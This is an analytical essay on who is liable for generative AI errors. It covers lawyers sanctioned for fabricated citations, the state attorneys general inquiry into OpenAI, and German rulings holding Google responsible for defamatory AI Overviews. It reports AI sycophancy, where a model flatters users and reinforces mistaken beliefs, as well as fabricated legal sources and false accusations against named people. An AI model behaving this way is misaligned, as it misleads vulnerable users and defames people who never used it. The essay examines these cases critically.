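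Some lawyers failed to check because they did not know they needed to. In September 2025 a California appeals court imposed a record $10,000 fine on a lawyer after finding that nearly all the legal quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. He said he had not known that generative AI often invents legal sources, and so had not checked them against a more reliable source, according to 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*. Dans's third point, education, is meant to address this kind of ignorance.

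It would have done less for a lawyer whom Brinsa describes in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*. He chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. After he learned that some of his quotations were invented, he filed a corrected version that only removed the quotation marks and still described the cases wrongly. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself and spared the firm. One case can't show that training fails in general, but this lawyer didn't fix his description of the cases even though he knew about the risk and, by then, where the error was.

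Dans can fairly say that people who neglect a duty still have it, and that settles the question of blame. But he also relies on supervision to explain why AI is acceptable in sensitive work, and that argument depends heavily on how many people actually supervise it. A hospital or law firm that adopts his rule would be wise to have a second person check the output, or use software that flags missing citations, rather than trust each user's diligence. UNC Law Library notes that one US state has moved in this direction by amending its court rules to require filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Filers can still sign a statement to that effect without reading the cases, but they can no longer plead ignorance.

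### Whether checking pays

Checking can also use up the time that AI saves. Suppose, again for illustration, that looking up a citation takes two minutes and reading the decision takes fifteen. Checking 20 citations would then take 40 minutes of looking up and five hours of reading. If the chatbot saved three hours of research, the lawyer seems to have lost time by using it.

But lawyers would need most of those five hours even without AI, because they must also read the precedents they find by hand before telling a court what they mean, so only the 40 minutes are extra. Similarly, the bar association's guidance allows lawyers who bill by the hour to charge for reviewing the output, but not for the hours that the tool saved them.

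The objection has more force when checking means repeating the whole task. Someone who asks for a summary of a 200-page report can't be sure it covers everything important without reading the report, and by then the summary has saved very little time. Dans's advice from February 2025 to weigh the consequences of failure before handing over a task helps here. A reader who only wants to know whether the report is worth reading can accept an imperfect summary, but a lawyer who is about to quote the report in court should read all of it.

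## When the company must answer for the error

Dans has changed his position on whether warning users relieves a company of responsibility. In November 2024, after Gemini told a student to die, he remarked in passing that a simple notice telling people not to trust the chatbot could not be enough to clear Google. A year later, in the essay that The Good Men Project republished, he argued that users had been warned "actively and passively", and that this was enough to make them responsible for errors they didn't check. In June 2026 he wrote that errors affecting hundreds of millions of people become a problem of responsibility, and this time he mainly meant the company's.

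### ChatGPT and the attorneys general

Dans wrote the June post after the attorneys general of 42 US states opened an investigation into OpenAI. He was surprised only that it had taken so long. Their subpoena covers personal and health data, the protection of minors, training, advertising, how OpenAI retains its users, and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. Dans infers that the investigators are past trying to understand a new technology and are now looking at where a chatbot can do real harm. He may be right, but a subpoena is a request for information and doesn't show that OpenAI broke any law.

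Dans's best evidence on sycophancy comes from OpenAI, which admitted that an update to GPT-4o had made ChatGPT too eager to please and that its tests before release were not equipped to catch the change. Dans thinks this hardly matters in a trivial conversation, but with a vulnerable person, constant agreement can strengthen a mistaken view of reality, feed a personal conflict or reinforce a dark mood.

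His rule about checking doesn't help much here. Anyone can look up a court decision, but no database records whether a man's colleagues are plotting against him. Sycophancy also discourages checking, because people tend to verify what they doubt, and he has little reason to check if he is convinced of the plot. Dans had noticed sycophancy by November 2025, when he wrote that generative AI often creates "answers you want to hear", but at that time he used it as part of his case for blaming the user.

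Dans is even more worried about health. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had worked with more than 170 mental health specialists on how ChatGPT handles suicide, self-harm, psychosis, mania and emotional dependence. Dans welcomes this but asks how many of these safeguards existed when hundreds of millions of people were already using ChatGPT. He also cites OpenAI's estimates that about 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with signs of suicidal thoughts or plans. For every 100 million weekly users, that is 70,000 people in the first group and 150,000 in the second.

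These figures measure how many people in distress talk to ChatGPT. They don't measure how many it harmed or helped, and a population that large would include many people in crisis even if chatbots didn't exist. But the figures mean that OpenAI knows such people are among its users and has to design for them.

Dans accepts that every technology makes mistakes, and he gives OpenAI credit for parental controls, emergency protocols and better monitoring. But he is troubled that people now routinely ask chatbots about medication, anxiety and family problems, where a plausible wrong answer can do serious damage. He asks who should bear the consequences when false information causes harm, and compares the inquiry with a German case about Google that he had discussed a couple of days earlier.

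### What Google's AI wrote about two publishers

The German case concerned the AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google shows above its search results. In January 2026, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam" to searches for a Munich publishing house. Anyone who accepted the suggestion got an overview that began with "Yes" and linked the publisher to dubious business practices. It listed features of the alleged scam, such as subscription traps and frequent name changes, and ended with advice for victims. One version also named a subsidiary.

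The AI had confused the two publishers with other companies. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning about one of those companies, didn't mention the publishers.

The publishers' lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form. They filled it in, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. A search on 10 February had produced much the same text.

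On 28 May a Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making most of these claims (case 26 O 869/26) or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Under German law, whoever causes an infringement of this kind must end it, even if they are not at fault. Search engines are an exception. Since a 2018 decision by the Federal Court of Justice, their operators have had to act on other people's pages only after receiving specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance. The Federal Court reasoned that people need search engines to find anything online, and that no operator can vet the whole web.

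Google wanted the same treatment for its overviews. It argued that they only display information from other sites, that the publishers' complaint had not revealed an obvious violation, and that customers really had complained about the publisher on review sites.

The Munich judges treated the overview as Google's own statement because the AI had answered the question in its own words and order and, above all, had made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. They reasoned that only Google controls the AI, and that it can check an overview against those pages without contacting anyone. They also rejected the argument that overviews are necessary, since people can find their way around the web with links alone.

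At the hearing, Google also said that users can follow the links and know they should not trust AI blindly. Dans had made a very similar argument six months earlier. The judges answered that the chance to disprove a statement does not normally excuse whoever made it. They compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, where a publisher can be liable for a false claim even if the article inside corrects it. They added that the overview would lose much of its value if users had to check every link themselves.

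They also saw a gap in the law. The publishers couldn't sue the linked sites, which had never made the claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, victims of less obvious ones would have nobody to hold liable.

The publishers failed to show that a claim about their working with a debt collector was false, so that claim stood. The judgment was an interim injunction that required Google to stop and to pay 80% of the court costs, but it awarded no damages. Google announced an appeal, as Connor (2026) reported in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*. But the case ended in an out-of-court settlement, according to Fabbretti (2026) in *La IA de Google acusó a un médico de un delito*, who adds that outsiders don't know whether money changed hands. No higher court has therefore reviewed the Munich court's reasoning.

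### The doctor in Aachen

A second court soon adopted it. In August 2026 a senior doctor in Aachen learned from a colleague what appeared when someone searched for his name in AI Mode, a part of Google Search in which an AI writes a full answer. Vallejo (2026) recounts in *Alemania pone en aprietos el Modo IA de Google* that, according to the answer, he had harassed his secretary on a business trip, lost his job, received a suspended sentence for sexual assault and left with a six-figure payoff. The events were real, but they concerned another former member of the hospital's staff. None of the news articles that the AI linked as sources named the doctor.

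The doctor wrote to Google the same day. Pfitzer (2026) reports in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* that Google declined to act, even after his lawyer sent a formal letter on 15 September. On 24 September the regional court in Aachen banned three versions of the text (case 8 O 268/26). The judges held that Google could easily have checked them. If Google had put the doctor's objections to its own AI, they wrote, it would have found that the statements were false.

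That is a strange test to recommend, since a lawyer in *Mata* relied on much the same one and it failed. The Munich judges proposed comparing the text with the linked articles, which is much safer.

The Aachen court issued its order without hearing Google, and in late October Fabbretti reported that the company could still challenge it. She also describes a 2025 case with the opposite outcome, in which a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI against a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement.

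German courts have also ruled for Google. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons' AI Overview lawsuit* reports that surgeons lost a case in Frankfurt because the overview, read in full, was "ultimately not false". On 1 June 2026 a Berlin regional court, LG Berlin II (2026), found that Google was not itself using perfume brands when its AI answers named cheap imitations of them, partly because the answers reflected the linked search results. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the Munich and Berlin rulings, finds them compatible, because an answer is more likely to count as the provider's own the further it departs from its sources. By that reasoning, hallucinations are the errors most likely to make a company liable, since often no source supports them.

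### Who could have checked

Whether Dans contradicts himself depends on who suffers from the error and whether that person could have caught it. A lawyer who files an invented precedent chose the tool, could have looked up the case and had a duty to the court to do so, so the November 2025 rule applies. The June 2026 post doesn't contradict that rule, because a lawyer's duty to a court doesn't settle what OpenAI owes to anyone else. If a driver ignores a warning light and the brakes are defective, both the driver and the manufacturer may be at fault.

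Some companies are in the same position as the lawyer. In one German case, an association sued a beauty clinic over statements by the chatbot on its website. The higher regional court in Hamm held the clinic responsible under unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, as Vetrugno notes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer organisation, has put the judgment online. The clinic is a business, but in Dans's terms it is also a professional user that let a chatbot speak to customers without checking what it told them.

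The Aachen doctor is at the other extreme. He had not used the tool, he learned of the text only because a colleague saw it, and he could not have prevented it by being careful. The November 2025 essay doesn't cover people like him or the two publishers. Readers may well be careless to believe the AI, but that doesn't make the doctor responsible for what it wrote. Dans's three positions are compatible in this case.

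Dans's positions conflict over the ordinary user who asks a chatbot about medication and believes the answer. This user received the same warning as the lawyer, so by Dans's argument of November 2025 the error is the user's. Yet a year earlier he thought a warning could not be enough, and in June 2026 he treated bad health advice as something the company may have to answer for.

Dans could be defended on the grounds that the essay was about professionals, or that his 2024 remark concerned abuse, since no amount of checking protects a student from a message telling him to die. Both defences are partly convincing. But in the passage on makers and users, Dans justifies shifting the responsibility by the warning alone and does not mention training or access to a database. In the same essay he also blames the errors on developers' carelessness and choice of design, which makes it harder to see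 why a warning should free them from the consequences. He did not argue in 2025 that a warning is enough only for people with the skill and the means to act on it, though that would be a sensible rule and would largely reconcile the three statements.

People who use a search engine have an even better excuse. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* calls this "imposed AI", since they wanted an ordinary search and may know less about the risks than someone who opens a chatbot on purpose. The notice that AI responses may include mistakes comes at the end of the overview, in small grey letters, and is a weak remedy for people's habit of trusting Google's results. Dans opens an April 2026 post, whose title refers to the day the search engine decided to stop being neutral, by describing how Google spent years building that habit worldwide.

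Following the links may not help these users either. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the start-up Oumi, which found that 91% of the AI Overviews it examined were correct, but that the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct ones. A reader who checked the links would therefore have trouble telling those correct answers from the wrong ones.

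### Arguments for and against liability

Security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders support the Munich outcome and cite an earlier suit against Air Canada as a precedent. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center quotes them as arguing that letting businesses blame faulty AI would be "a massive handout to companies". They say it would also reward misbehaviour, whereas liability encourages companies to build more trustworthy systems.

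Kalai and colleagues criticised tests in which a model loses nothing by guessing. A company that never pays for its AI's errors is in much the same position, and liability could act as an incentive in the way that deducting points for wrong answers would.

Checking also usually takes the company less work than it takes its users. If 10,000 people read a false overview and each spends two minutes checking the links, they spend 333 hours in total, while Google could build one automatic comparison into its system. Liability should also appeal to an opponent of bans because it leaves the tool in use.

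The main argument against holding companies liable is that they may become too cautious. TCI Law points out that Google could avoid most claims by having its AI make no negative statements about anyone. Then someone asking whether a suspicious email is phishing would get no useful answer. Likewise, too high a penalty for wrong answers would push a model towards never answering.

The Munich judges required Google to show that most of the damaging factual claims were true, and they did not accept anonymous customer reviews as sufficient proof. If applied strictly, that requirement could keep Google from warning people in an overview about a shop that really does cheat its customers. The AI could partly solve this by attributing the complaints to the reviewers, which would also be more accurate.

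A common compromise is to make a company liable only once someone has reported the error. The Munich judges wrote that one might consider a duty to check only after notice, and they left the question open, although TCI Law reads their judgment as rejecting the compromise. The publishers in Munich and the doctor in Aachen had each complained twice, so neither court had to decide whether Google is liable for an error that nobody has reported. Both courts expected Google to investigate a complaint properly, even when the falsehood isn't obvious at first glance, which seems a modest demand.

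However, notice works less well for generated text than for links. Google can remove a link once, but LG Berlin II observed that Google's AI writes a new text for every query, so the same falsehood can return in different words. The doctor found similar accusations when he tried other search terms. Victims must also discover the text before they can report it, and few people regularly search for their own name with the word "scam".

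TCI Law suggests putting a prominent warning at the top of each overview as a quick first step. That would help the person with the suspicious email, who could then ask someone else before clicking, but it would do much less for the doctor, whose name would still appear beside another man's conviction.
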